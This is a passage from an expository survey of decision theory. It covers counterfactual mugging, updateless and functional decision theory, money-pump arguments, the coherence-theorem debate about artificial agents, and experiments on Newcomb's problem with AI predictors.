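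Her resolution is harder to defend than those in Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle. If the coin lands tails, keeping the resolution leaves her $100 poorer than if she had never made it, so it fails both Gauthier's test and McClennen's condition that the earlier and later selves both gain. But if she drops the resolution on tails for this reason, the predictor will have foreseen this and would have paid her nothing on heads.

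Whether a resolute agent pays depends on when she hears of the game, and in Nesov's own version she has made no resolution that she could keep or drop. An updateless agent pays whenever she hears of it. The last column of the table rests on the assumption that the updateless agent judges policies by the beliefs she held before the prediction.

| When the agent first hears of the game | Resolute CDT | Resolute EDT | Updateless |
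|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| After the prediction, before she learns how the coin landed | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| After she learns that it landed tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

Writers often merge two ideas that differ in the bottom row. One is that a rational agent carries out a plan she adopted. The other is that she acts on a plan she would have adopted had she considered the matter in time. The two ideas can also conflict. Suppose she hears of the game early, makes an arithmetic mistake, and resolves to refuse. If resolute choice is a matter of inner commitment, she refuses, but an updateless agent who spots the mistake pays.

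Someone who keeps a plan she adopted can defend doing so as cooperation with her earlier self, who relied on her. Someone who acts on a hypothetical plan can't use this defence, because her earlier self never thought about the game. She has to argue that the policy's value from an earlier standpoint is itself a reason to act on it now.

### Cohesive, updateless and functional decision theory

Three theories turn the second idea into a rule, and each takes the earlier standpoint from a different place.

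Meacham's cohesive decision theory takes it from the agent's initial credences, meaning her degrees of belief before she learned anything. The agent ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ_w ic(w : S) · iu(w).

Here iu(w) is the utility she initially gave to a possible world w, and ic(w : S) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows S. The supposition can be evidential or causal. She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for the problem she faces.

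Under the evidential version, she should pay in Nesov's game if her initial credences give heads a probability of one half. Under the causal version, following a strategy must also count as a cause of the prediction. Meacham stresses that she needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, and in this he differs from McClennen, Gauthier and Bratman. She still uses what she has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of knowledge, but she ranks the strategies themselves by her initial credences.

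Wei Dai proposed what became known as updateless decision theory a few months after Nesov's post. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) asks how to design a program that receives an input and must return an output. The designer gives the program a list of possible worlds, also described as programs, with a weight for each world and a measure of how good each outcome is. When the program receives an input, it works out what would happen in each world if it returned each possible output, including worlds in which a predictor computes what the program would do. It never lowers a world's weight, even when the input rules that world out. The earlier standpoint is therefore the set of weights the designer built in.

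Dai applies this to Nesov's game with a starting balance of $100. A program that pays ends with nothing if the coin lands so that the predictor asks for the money. If the coin lands the other way and the predictor is accurate, the program ends with $10,100, so its average is $5,050. A program that refuses has $100 either way. Paying is better by $4,950 on average, and learning how the coin landed changes neither average.

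A program like this can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an urn starts with five red and five white balls, and the program must state the probability that the next ball drawn is red. It sees each ball as it comes out, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The program gets the best average score by stating the share of red balls among those left, just as an ordinary Bayesian would. Updating on evidence and choosing the best policy in advance diverge only when what the agent would do after one observation affects the results after another, as when someone predicts her choice.

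Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, presents a later version that ranks whole mappings f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

M(f, E) is the program's estimate of how likely the history E is if it implements the mapping f from inputs to outputs, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The program finds the best mapping before it receives any input, and then looks up the output that mapping gives for the input it receives. This helps if, for example, two copies of the program receive different inputs and win a prize only if they choose differently.

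In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the agent's model of the world as it stands before she takes account of her present observation. A CDT agent who observes x discards every possibility in which she would not have observed it. In functional decision theory (FDT), observing x only determines which output of her decision procedure she is now choosing. She picks the act a that maximises

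E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where V is the value of the outcome, P is her probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and "do" means setting the procedure's output for x to a. When she imagines refusing on tails, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw a refusal and would have paid nothing on heads. If her model still gives heads a probability of one half, paying is better by $4,950. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation that ranks whole policies, as in the later version of Dai's theory, but say that the difference does not matter for the cases in their paper.

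Treating a choice as the output of a procedure is not enough to make an agent pay. Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory also treats choices this way, yet LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes its answer to Nesov's game as seemingly undefined. An agent has a reason to pay only if heads keeps its weight in her model, because if she removes heads before choosing, what the predictor would have done on heads no longer matters to her.

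| Theory | What the agent acts on | Earlier standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute choice | The plan she adopted | The moment she adopted it |
| Cohesive decision theory | The best strategy for all decision problems | Her initial credences |
| Updateless decision theory | The best output, or the best mapping from inputs to outputs | The weights the program began with |
| Functional decision theory | The best output for what she observes | Her model of the world before the present observation |

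### Two blackmail letters

Hypothetical plans look most attractive when someone tries to exploit the agent. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer has information that would cost him and the agent $1,000,000 each if it became public. He has written a program, which he cannot stop once it starts, that will publish the information unless she sends him $1,000 within a day. He starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay when the letter arrives, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, and this makes them good targets for blackmail.

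An FDT agent refuses, so a perfect predictor never blackmails her. Now suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 per cent of the time. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while paying costs $1,000. She still refuses, even after she receives the letter and knows that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1 per cent.

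In another letter case, the agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to ask for $1,000. It sends the letter only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is then proof that the house has no termites. But a policy of paying doesn't prevent termites, and it costs her $1,000 whenever there are none, so before the letter arrives, refusing is the better policy under both CDT and EDT. An updateless EDT agent therefore refuses. A CDT agent who has received the letter also refuses, so following the earlier policy here involves no sacrifice by CDT's standards.

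### The Bomb

The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a case in which acting on such a policy is fatal. A 2026 essay on LessWrong, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, retells it with some changes. The last person in the universe faces two transparent boxes and must take one. The left box contains a live bomb, and taking it will burn her to death. The right box contains a glitter bomb, and taking it will leave her with hours of cleaning. A predictor, now long dead, put the live bomb in the left box if it expected her to take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left one. Otherwise, it put nothing in the left box. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases.

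Suppose she counts the cleaning as a loss of $100 and her death as a loss of $1 billion. A policy of taking the left box then costs her 10⁻²⁴ × $1 billion on average, far less than a cent, while a policy of taking the right box costs about $100. Under FDT, she should take the left box, even though she can see the bomb in it.

According to the essay, MacAskill and the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog regard this as decisive against FDT, and Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, calls the recommendation "insane". The agent loses her life and gains nothing by taking the left box, since she knows what both boxes contain, no other person exists who could benefit from her choice, and nobody will ever predict her again.

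Defenders answer that the critics look only at the rare person who sees the bomb. Of 10²⁴ people with a policy of taking the left box, about one burns to death and the rest find it empty and have nothing to clean. Nearly everyone with the opposite policy has to clean up glitter. Yudkowsky and Soares reason the same way when they say their agent refuses to pay a blackmailer who has misjudged her because it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who refuses. According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, they judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. The critics can accept all these figures and still ask what the agent should do when she is in front of the bomb and already knows that she is the one exception.

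Another answer is that she may be a simulation the predictor is running to find out what she would do. Taking the left box would then spare the real person the cleaning. But this gives her a causal reason to take it, as in Neal's argument about simulated participants, so it doesn't support FDT in particular. The LessWrong essay omits the simulation as unnecessary to the case. It also concedes that anyone in this situation in real life should doubt the set-up or her own sanity, but that reply is ruled out when the facts of the case are stipulated.

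The Bomb case and the misdirected blackmail letter have the same structure. In each, the agent can see that the predictor was wrong about her, and following the best policy leaves her far worse off than departing from it would. Anyone who would take the right-hand box because she can see the bomb has the same reason to pay the blackmailer whose letter she is holding. The cases feel different partly because refusing a blackmailer seems admirable in itself.

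Gauthier's test is less demanding than FDT. Even if the agent had resolved to take the left box, keeping the resolution when she faces a live bomb would leave her worse off than never having made it, so she may take the right box. The predictor will have foreseen this, and she will have to spend a few hours cleaning. A defender of adopted plans can therefore reject FDT's answer and still be resolute in Newcomb's problem.

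### Which earlier standpoint?

The value of a policy depends on the beliefs used to assess it. If an agent's chosen standpoint gives heads a probability h, then paying in Nesov's game is better when

10,000h > 100(1 − h),

or when h is above 1/101, about 1 per cent. From a standpoint that already includes the result of the toss, h is zero and she should refuse. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the usual figure of one half comes from. The coin is deterministic, so the half describes what somebody did not know at some time. The answer to the puzzle depends on whose ignorance that was, and when.

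Meacham considers several candidates for the agent's initial credences. Her first actual credences seem arbitrary, since it is unclear why they should matter more than her last ones. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, which he calls ur-priors. Philosophers disagree about whether these would be the same for everyone. A third option is the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation. Because an agent may not know what her initial credences were, Meacham also offers a version in which she averages over what they might have been and uses her present utilities. Even so, if the result of a toss were part of her initial credences, no cohesive theory would have her pay.

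An agent who chooses a policy from a standpoint with very little information also has to consider predictors she has not met. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Nesov's predictor. This resembles Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Nesov's predictor otherwise, a policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 10,000p dollars, so she should pay only if p is below about 0.33.

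Some commenters reply that p is close to zero once Nesov's predictor is standing in front of her. But she learned that by observation, and an updateless agent is not supposed to use observations to change how she weights outcomes when ranking policies. If she may use the fact that she has met this predictor, these commenters need to explain why she may not also use the fact that the coin landed tails. A better reply is that nothing makes No-mega more likely than an opposite predictor who pays people for being willing to pay. If the two are equally likely and pay equal amounts, they cancel out. This reply relies on a judgement about prior probabilities that may be reasonable but does not follow from any of the theories.

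Meacham's critics have asked why it would be reasonable for anyone to act on credences she has since improved. He answers that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, the complaint assumes what it is supposed to prove. He thinks we should judge a theory by whether its prescriptions are intuitively correct, but he admits that his own theory, cohesive decision theory, has some strange ones. For example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects that she will start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory tells her to go. A sophisticated agent would stay at home because she expects to drink. Cohesive decision theory ranks strategies as though the agent will follow them, so the same expectation doesn't keep the alcoholic away.

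### Possibilities the agent had not considered

So far, the agent's earlier standpoint has included every relevant possibility, even if it gave some of them the wrong probability. But real people and programs fail to think of many things. An agent who has never conceived of No-mega has no prior probability for it, so the policy she would have chosen may be a poor one. If she sticks to it regardless, her earlier ignorance determines what she does.

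In 2023, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed open-minded updatelessness as a remedy. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, she revises her prior to include it and re-ranks her policies by the revised prior. She does not re-rank them in response to evidence about possibilities she had already considered.

Suppose the agent had settled on paying in Nesov's game without thinking of No-mega. She now thinks of it and judges that she would have given it a probability of 40 per cent. By the revised prior, paying is worth 0.6 × $4,950 = $2,970 and refusing is worth 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,000, so she changes her policy to refusing. Hearing that the coin landed tails would not have changed her policy, because she had already allowed for tails when she chose it.

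The proposal depends on separating a new idea from new evidence, which often arrive together. People usually think of a strange kind of predictor because they have met one or heard of one. The agent must then ask what probability she would have given such a predictor had she thought of it earlier, ignoring what made her think of it now. An opponent could also try to change her policy by choosing which possibilities to mention. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* describes the proposal as an attempt to keep agents from being stuck with the uninformed commitments of their past selves, and expresses doubt that it works.

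### Commitment instead of rational choice

The same essay suggests that the two sides in the dispute over the Bomb are answering different questions. One, which belongs to decision theory, is which choice is rational. The other, which belongs to what the essay calls commitment theory, is which choices a person should make her future self carry out, even when they will be irrational. Someone following commitment theory begins with a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. She then pays Parfit's driver, refuses the blackmailer and takes the left box, out of loyalty to her past self. She can do so without believing that she can affect the past or that burning to death is rational.

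Like resolute choice, the great commitment is compatible with either CDT or EDT.

The proposal turns hypothetical plans into an adopted one. Someone who has made the great commitment and then meets Nesov's predictor has never thought about this particular game, but she has adopted a general plan that covers it. She is a resolute agent with an unusually broad resolution. She can therefore answer the charge that she is obeying a plan she never made, but she still needs a reason to keep the plan when that means losing $100 or her life. According to the essay, whether a person could keep it in front of the bomb is an empirical question.

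The essay calls the commitment tautologically good. For a CDT agent, this is true at most for predictions that haven't been made yet. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, she would change how she decides in future problems but keep using CDT in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. If the commitment also covers a Newcomb's problem in which the prediction was made before she committed, it will cost her $1,000. The essay responds that hardly anyone has been predicted in such detail. That makes the exception unimportant in practice, but commitment theory and FDT still give a CDT agent different reasons, and sometimes recommend different choices.

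Dai objects in the comments that the proposal gives up the word "rational" too early. He would first want to rule out a simpler account, on which people should always do what is rational and never need to force themselves to be irrational. The essay's author agrees that the framing ultimately fails, because a full justification must address metaphysical questions about what a choice can determine. The author defends the framing mainly as a way to make the advice easier to accept.

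## Money pumps: why predictors come up where none is present

Newcomb-like problems also come up in the debate about money pumps, although the standard money pump contains no predictor. A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for something she could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that the preferences that lead her to pay are irrational. A resolute agent can avoid paying without changing her preferences, so the argument works only if there is a reason to reject resolute choice. Writers on both sides have looked for such a reason in cases with predictors.

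### A contract and three offers

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955 in which a dean has three contracts on his desk for a new member of staff:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate cares about rank when the salaries are close and about money when they are further apart. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These cyclic preferences conflict with expected utility theory because no assignment of utilities can represent all three.

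She already has contract A. The dean offers to replace A with C for $20, then C with B for $20, then B with A for another $20. If she is myopic, she accepts every offer and ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

If she is sophisticated and knows the offers in advance, she foresees that she would pay to get A back once she had B. Accepting B would leave her with A and $60 less, and she prefers C to that. So she pays $20 for C and stops there. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, notes that even McClennen accepted that backward induction stops this pump. Rabinowicz then found that a persistent dean, who repeats an offer when she refuses it, can pump a sophisticated agent too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, replaced that scheme with a shorter one, the Upfront Money Pump.

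In this version, the dean starts by asking for money to leave her alone. She knows the whole tree from the beginning:

```
The dean asks for $20 to leave her with contract A
 |
 |-- She pays
 |      A, minus $20
 |
 |-- She refuses, and he offers to replace A with B
        |
        |-- She accepts
        |      B
        |
        |-- She refuses, and he offers to replace A with C
               |
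               |-- She accepts
               |      C
               |
               |-- She refuses
                      A
```

Suppose $20 is too little to change how she ranks any two contracts. If the dean offers C, she will accept, because she prefers C to A. When he offers B, she is in effect choosing between B and C, so she will take B. When he asks for the $20, she is in effect choosing between B and A minus $20, so she will pay. She could have kept A without paying by refusing all three times.

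Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the scheme so that it costs her a million dollars. Suppose that a difference of one cent never changes her ranking of two contracts. The dean can then make a long series of offers before the last one, each costing one cent more than the next. She always prefers the current offer to the one she would otherwise accept next, so she accepts the first, which leaves her with A and costs her $1,000,000.02.

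The scheme also avoids a common objection to backward induction, that it assumes people would keep choosing rationally, and expect to, even after an irrational choice. The Upfront Money Pump requires only the weaker assumption that the candidate stays rational, and expects to, as long as she has made no irrational choice so far. Suppose refusing to pay and refusing B were both rational. When the dean offered B, she would then expect to take C if she refused. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B would be irrational after all. If refusing to pay is rational, she must therefore expect to end up with B. But she prefers A minus $20 to B, so refusing to pay is irrational too.

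Gustafsson thinks it is rational for her to pay, given her preferences. He criticises the preferences instead, because their cyclic structure prevents her from keeping A for free.

A resolute agent can plan to refuse all three offers. When the dean offers C, she turns it down, although she would accept it if it were his only offer. She keeps A and her $20. Her resolution passes Gauthier's test, since without it she would have paid and still ended up with A.

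However, no plan is best for her in the ordinary sense, because whichever contract she plans to get, she must refuse an offer she prefers along the way. To keep A for free she must refuse C, to get C she must refuse B, and to get B she must refuse to pay $20 for A. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if some of its options are still worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if none are. Resolute choice protects her if her cycle is benign, but gives her no plan to adopt if it is vicious.

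A resolute agent rejects the argument's claim that she would accept C. That claim assumes that only her preference between C and A matters at that point, not her plan or the dean's earlier offers. This assumption is decision-tree separability, which *Money-Pump Arguments* takes for granted at first and defends in a later section. Gustafsson's money pumps for three of the four axioms of expected utility theory rely on it, and his argument for the remaining axiom relies on those three.

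### Six accounts of resolve

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops being a plausible reply to money pumps once someone explains how it works. He finds six explanations in the literature. In a 1997 paper that Rabinowicz quotes, McClennen expected the right account to combine three of them, but said he had not yet worked out one that fully satisfied him.

| Approach | What happens when the dean offers C to someone who planned to refuse |
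|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | She prefers C but refuses it |
| Revision | Her plan has changed her preferences, so she now prefers A |
| Constraint | Her plan has left her unable to accept |
| Second-order | She prefers C, but a preference for being steadfast makes her refuse |
| Fine-grained | She prefers having A and keeping to her plan to having C and breaking it |
| Conservative | She keeps to a plan unless she prefers not to, so she accepts C |

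Gustafsson objects to the counter-preferential approach because he thinks it is irrational to choose against one's own preference. He describes outcomes so that they include everything the agent cares about, so if she prefers C all things considered, nothing is left to count in favour of A. Gauthier answers that she is better off for having had the plan. Gustafsson, following Bratman, replies that this was a reason to adopt the plan but is no reason to keep it, because the alternative is now C rather than the loss of $20. They would disagree in the same way about drinking Kavka's toxin. The pump cannot show which of them is right, because Gustafsson assumes that the agent's reasons come only from her present preferences, which the resolute agent denies.

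If the candidate revises her preferences, she does not have to act against them. But Gustafsson thinks this concedes his point, because if she must give up her cyclic preferences to keep her money, something was wrong with them. He also says that the tree should show every choice she has, so changing her preferences should appear as an extra option, and one can attach a cost to it that makes it unattractive. A defender could answer with Parfit's traveller, who MacIntosh thought should come to value keeping her word more than $1,000. The traveller gains by changing her preferences, although her original ones satisfied expected utility theory, so gaining from such a change does not prove that the old preferences were irrational. Gustafsson could reply that the driver responds to what the traveller is like, while the dean makes the same offers whatever the candidate is like.

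The constraint approach amounts to binding. Gustafsson finds it implausible that merely adopting a plan makes someone unable to say yes. If she does have a way to make herself unable, that is again an extra option that may carry a cost. It is better to claim only that she will refuse, not that she has to. Rabinowicz proposes a procedure called wise choice, in which an agent considers only plans that she expects to carry out if she adopts them. Someone who knows that she keeps her plans can count on refusing C, so she doesn't need to pay the $20. This explains why she can rely on the plan at the start, but not why it is rational to refuse C when the dean offers it.

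Gustafsson says that a second-order preference for being steadfast is one of the things the agent cares about, so it belongs in her overall preferences between outcomes. A defender can accept this and adopt the fine-grained approach, which includes in the description of each outcome whether the agent kept her plan. The original tree then no longer describes the agent's choice correctly.

Gustafsson limits how finely one may describe outcomes. Without a limit, anyone could defend any series of choices by claiming to care about some detail of it. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. He thinks it is not rational to care about keeping to an old plan for its own sake, since the reasons for adopting it no longer apply. He thinks the same of caring about having been money pumped, because the lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost.

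Machina used the example of a mother to argue that the earlier part of a decision tree can matter. She has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and would rather toss a coin than pick one of them herself. The coin favours Abigail. The mother now wants Abigail to have the treat, although before the toss she was indifferent about which child got it. Gustafsson answers that she cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. A defender of resolute choice can say the same about keeping a plan. The dispute is then about why it is rational to care about fairness for its own sake but not about constancy. Gustafsson acknowledges that his restriction is substantive and departs from a purely formal theory of rationality.

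Someone can also reject the money-pump argument without defending resolute choice. Rabinowicz accepts that a sophisticated agent with cyclic preferences will pay, but denies that this shows her preferences are irrational. He compares her to a married couple who share their assets but decide separately. Suppose the wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader can let the wife exchange x for y, the husband y for z, and the wife z for x, charging a fee each time. The couple loses money, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has made an irrational choice. Rabinowicz thinks that one person at different times is in much the same position. Resolve would help such a person, but he regards it as a desirable ability, not a requirement of rationality.

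### Gaps in preferences

The conservative approach does not help against the Upfront Money Pump, because the candidate prefers C to A, but it can help an agent who has no preference between two options. The approach became the subject of an online dispute about AI safety in 2023, after the philosopher Elliott Thornley published *There are no coherence theorems*.

Writers on AI safety had often claimed that certain theorems show that agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. These writers inferred that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none establishes the claim about dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for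 example, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it does not involve dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments do connect violations of the axioms with losses, but only with assumptions that one can reject.

A commenter offered a short proof that an agent has no cyclic preferences if it puts a price on every exchange and nobody can money pump it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles is not enough to show that the agent maximizes expected utility. The commenter agreed that the proof assumes completeness, the axiom that, for any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

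Thornley doubts completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album might not prefer either one to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

Suppose she has the egg and the dollar. She can exchange them for the album, and then exchange the album for the egg alone. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she loses a dollar for nothing. Unlike the candidate with cyclic preferences, she is free to refuse.

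Thornley proposes that she never choose anything she ranks below an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album. He argues that the policy never makes her choose against a preference, as long as she knows the decision tree, uses backward induction, and has transitive strict preferences. If the policy ruled out one option at a later choice and left her with another she liked even less, she would rank both below the option she had turned down. Foreseeing this, she would not have turned that option down.

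Gustafsson replied in the comments that this is the conservative approach to resolute choice and gives up separability. When she has the album, the egg alone is not worse than anything she can still get, and she should not care that she could have kept the dollar. He added that avoiding money pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, because she could also avoid them by having complete preferences.

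Gustafsson and Thornley were partly arguing about different things, since Gustafsson wanted to show what rationality requires and Thornley was asking what advanced artificial agents will be like. A designer might build a system that follows Thornley's policy without first proving that each act is rational when the system performs it, much as Bratman allowed for artificial planners. Gustafsson said he did not see why separability would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others.

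### What writers use predictors for

The only predictor in these trees is the agent, who predicts her own later choices. Writers still bring up Newcomb-like problems, partly to attack separability without relying on unusual preferences. If someone defends a preference cycle or gap because a resolute agent can live with it, Gustafsson can reply that getting rid of it would work just as well. He cannot say this about Parfit's traveller, whose preferences already satisfy every axiom and who would still be $9,000 better off as someone who pays the driver. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* appeals to updateless choice to argue that people can succeed in some decision problems only by rejecting separability, and concludes that Gustafsson's chain of arguments fails.

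An EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's original problem without giving up separability, so that case challenges separability only for causal decision theorists. Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes challenge it for evidential decision theorists too.

The attack also needs a premise linking doing well to being rational. Gustafsson could agree with Parfit that being irrational is sometimes beneficial. He cannot dismiss results altogether, since he infers from the candidate's payment that her preferences are irrational. But he counts paying for something one could have kept for free as a sign of irrationality, and does not count missing a sure benefit as one. The traveller whom the driver leaves behind has missed a benefit without paying anyone.

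This defence does not work for other predictor cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer's sophisticated CDT agent pays 20 cents to cancel a sale that she could have declined for free. Wells's sophisticated EDT agent pays $2,000 not to see a light, then takes a box for free, which she could also have done after seeing the light. Both agents want only money. According to one of Gustafsson's principles, preferences are irrational if they would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody should want money, so either the agent's theory of expected utility or sophisticated choice must be at fault. A resolute agent pays neither fee, which is evidence against separability. The evidence is not conclusive, because a sophisticated EDT agent avoids the 20-cent fee and a sophisticated CDT agent avoids the $2,000 one.

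Cases with predictors can also test whether a defence of sophisticated choice is general. Gustafsson argues that agents who follow expected utility theory avoid exploitation as long as they use foresight. He defends this even for an infinite series of trades, in which a trader gives the agent more money each time but takes it all back, with an extra charge, if she never stops. Arntzenius and colleagues had claimed that an agent who cannot bind herself must accept every trade. Gustafsson answers that if rationality required her to accept all the later trades, she would foresee the loss and refuse the first one, so it cannot require her to accept them all. His general claim is plausible when nobody predicts her choices, but the cases with the 20-cent and $2,000 fees, where someone does, are counterexamples unless one of the two theories of expected utility is mistaken.

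Another defence of sophisticated choice does not depend on whether anyone predicts what the agent will do. Gustafsson told Thornley that options the agent has lost give her no reason to choose one way or another now. The same applies to the traveller once she is home, since the driver can no longer leave her in the desert. Someone can consistently use this defence in both cases, but must then accept that a rational traveller who cannot bind herself will be stranded. Anyone who is sure that the traveller should pay needs a different reason for ignoring lost options in the money pump.

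Finally, a predictor can show where a result stops holding. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley's side of the dispute by proving that agents with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies. These agents follow a rule much like his policy. Among the plans acceptable now, they choose one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier point.

One of these proofs concerns an agent who makes a new plan at every step without asking whether she will keep to it. The proof assumes plan-independent probabilities, meaning that the probability of an event does not depend on what she plans to do after it. According to the article, this assumption fails in a sequential version of the transparent Newcomb problem devised by Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus.

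The earlier example with transparent boxes shows why the assumption is needed, because the agent's chance of finding the second box full depends on what she will do when she sees it. If she plans afresh at each step, she first plans to take one box but then takes both when she sees the million, so her plans conflict even if her preferences are complete.

The corresponding proof for sophisticated agents does not need the assumption. It shows that gaps in an agent's preferences do not put her at a disadvantage. But a sophisticated agent still does badly in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, whether or not her preferences have gaps.

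### Whether the gains carry over

Even if predictor cases refute separability as a universal principle, it may still hold in the dean's office. The traveller gains from her disposition to pay because the driver responds to it before she acts, whereas the dean responds only to what the candidate does. If the candidate refuses three times, she keeps A for free, whatever the dean expected. A critic of resolute choice could therefore adopt a narrower principle: options the agent can no longer reach are irrelevant unless someone has set the payoffs by predicting her choice. Under this principle, the traveller may pay the driver, but the candidate should still accept C, so the money-pump argument still works.

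A defender of resolute choice can answer that the candidate predicts her own choices. She refuses to pay the $20 because she expects to refuse C later, so her forecast takes the place of the driver's. But the driver can deny the traveller a ride whatever she does afterwards, whereas nobody can take the $20 unless the candidate hands it over. If she refuses the first two offers and then breaks her plan by accepting C, she has a contract she prefers to A and has paid nothing.

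The narrower principle still needs a reason why prediction makes a difference. Gustafsson's remark about lost options isn't one, because it applies to the traveller as much as to the candidate. Another reason might be that the traveller should pay because paying is the better policy. By that standard, refusing all three of the dean's offers also looks good, since it saves the candidate $20. But her preferences are cyclic, so she would rather have a policy that gets her C, and she has no best policy. The standard works better for the woman with the album, who has a policy that never costs her the dollar and never goes against her preferences.

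Thornley can therefore leave predictors out of his argument. His policy never requires anyone to choose against a preference, so it would not make the traveller pay the driver, and she would gain nothing if the driver could predict that she follows it. Predictor cases may weaken Gustafsson's reply to Thornley by casting doubt on separability, but they do not show that Thornley's policy is reasonable. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets predictors aside in a different way, by stating that its result covers only cases where probabilities do not depend on the agent's plans.

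A writer who claims that separability always holds, or that foresight protects everyone whose preferences fit expected utility theory, has to deal with predictors, because a single counterexample refutes a universal claim, however rare it is. Predictors also matter when a writer draws conclusions about agents that others can in fact predict. The dispute over coherence theorems, for example, is largely about the behaviour of software, which someone with access to the code may be able to predict.

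## Experiments with people and AI systems

Economists have tested how people carry out plans without a predictor. Other researchers have tested how people and AI systems respond to predictors, but usually by asking for a single choice. Few studies combine a predictor with a plan that someone could keep or abandon, so the evidence on sophisticated and resolute choice in Newcomb-like problems is mostly indirect.

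### Plans without a predictor

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naive, resolute or sophisticated?*, sorted experimental subjects into the three types, using "naive" for the myopic agent. Their decision trees contained gambles but no predictor. They recorded what subjects chose and how highly subjects valued a tree before entering it.

The television example shows why both measures help. At the start of her break, a myopic viewer and a resolute viewer would each value the chance to turn on the show at $10, because each plans to watch one episode. A sophisticated viewer expects to watch two, so the show is worth only $2 to her and she leaves it off. The valuation therefore distinguishes the sophisticated viewer from the other two, and the later choice separates those two because only the resolute viewer stops after one episode.

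Most of Hey and Lotito's subjects were naive or resolute, with naive subjects slightly more common, and very few were sophisticated. This counts against using sophisticated choice to predict what people do, though it does not show that the other types are more rational. The experiment also can't show whether the resolute subjects acted against their preferences or, like Machina's agent, still counted the risks they had already run.

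Nor does the result carry over directly to predictors, which can separate the types even among people with stable tastes who follow expected utility.

### Newcomb's problem for a few dollars

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, more philosophers favoured two boxes than one. The survey asked about a single choice, so a one-boxer may follow EDT or may think, like many of Schwarz's students, that she should have committed herself earlier. Respondents also had nothing to gain or lose by their answers.

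In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four preregistered studies with real money and 1,305 participants in total. In the basic task, Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and otherwise nothing. Participants knew that they could no longer change the contents, but nobody told them how accurate the AI was. The AI made no real predictions. In the first study, for example, the experimenters programmed it to "predict" one-boxing every time.

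In the control groups, a random device replaced the AI. The third study instead used imagined situations and compared versions with and without a prediction.

| Study | One-boxing without a prediction | One-boxing with an AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Second (601 people), no contact with the device or AI beforehand | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Second, with contact beforehand | 15.3% | 42.0% |
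| Third (303 people), imagined situations | 10.6% | 26.7% |

One-boxing against a random device forfeits a dollar under both CDT and EDT, so the control groups show how often people one-box through confusion or for unrelated reasons. Mentioning an AI prediction raised the one-boxing rate by 15 to 30 percentage points in the tasks with money.

It is less clear that the extra one-boxers were reasoning as EDT recommends. With these payoffs and a predictor of accuracy R,

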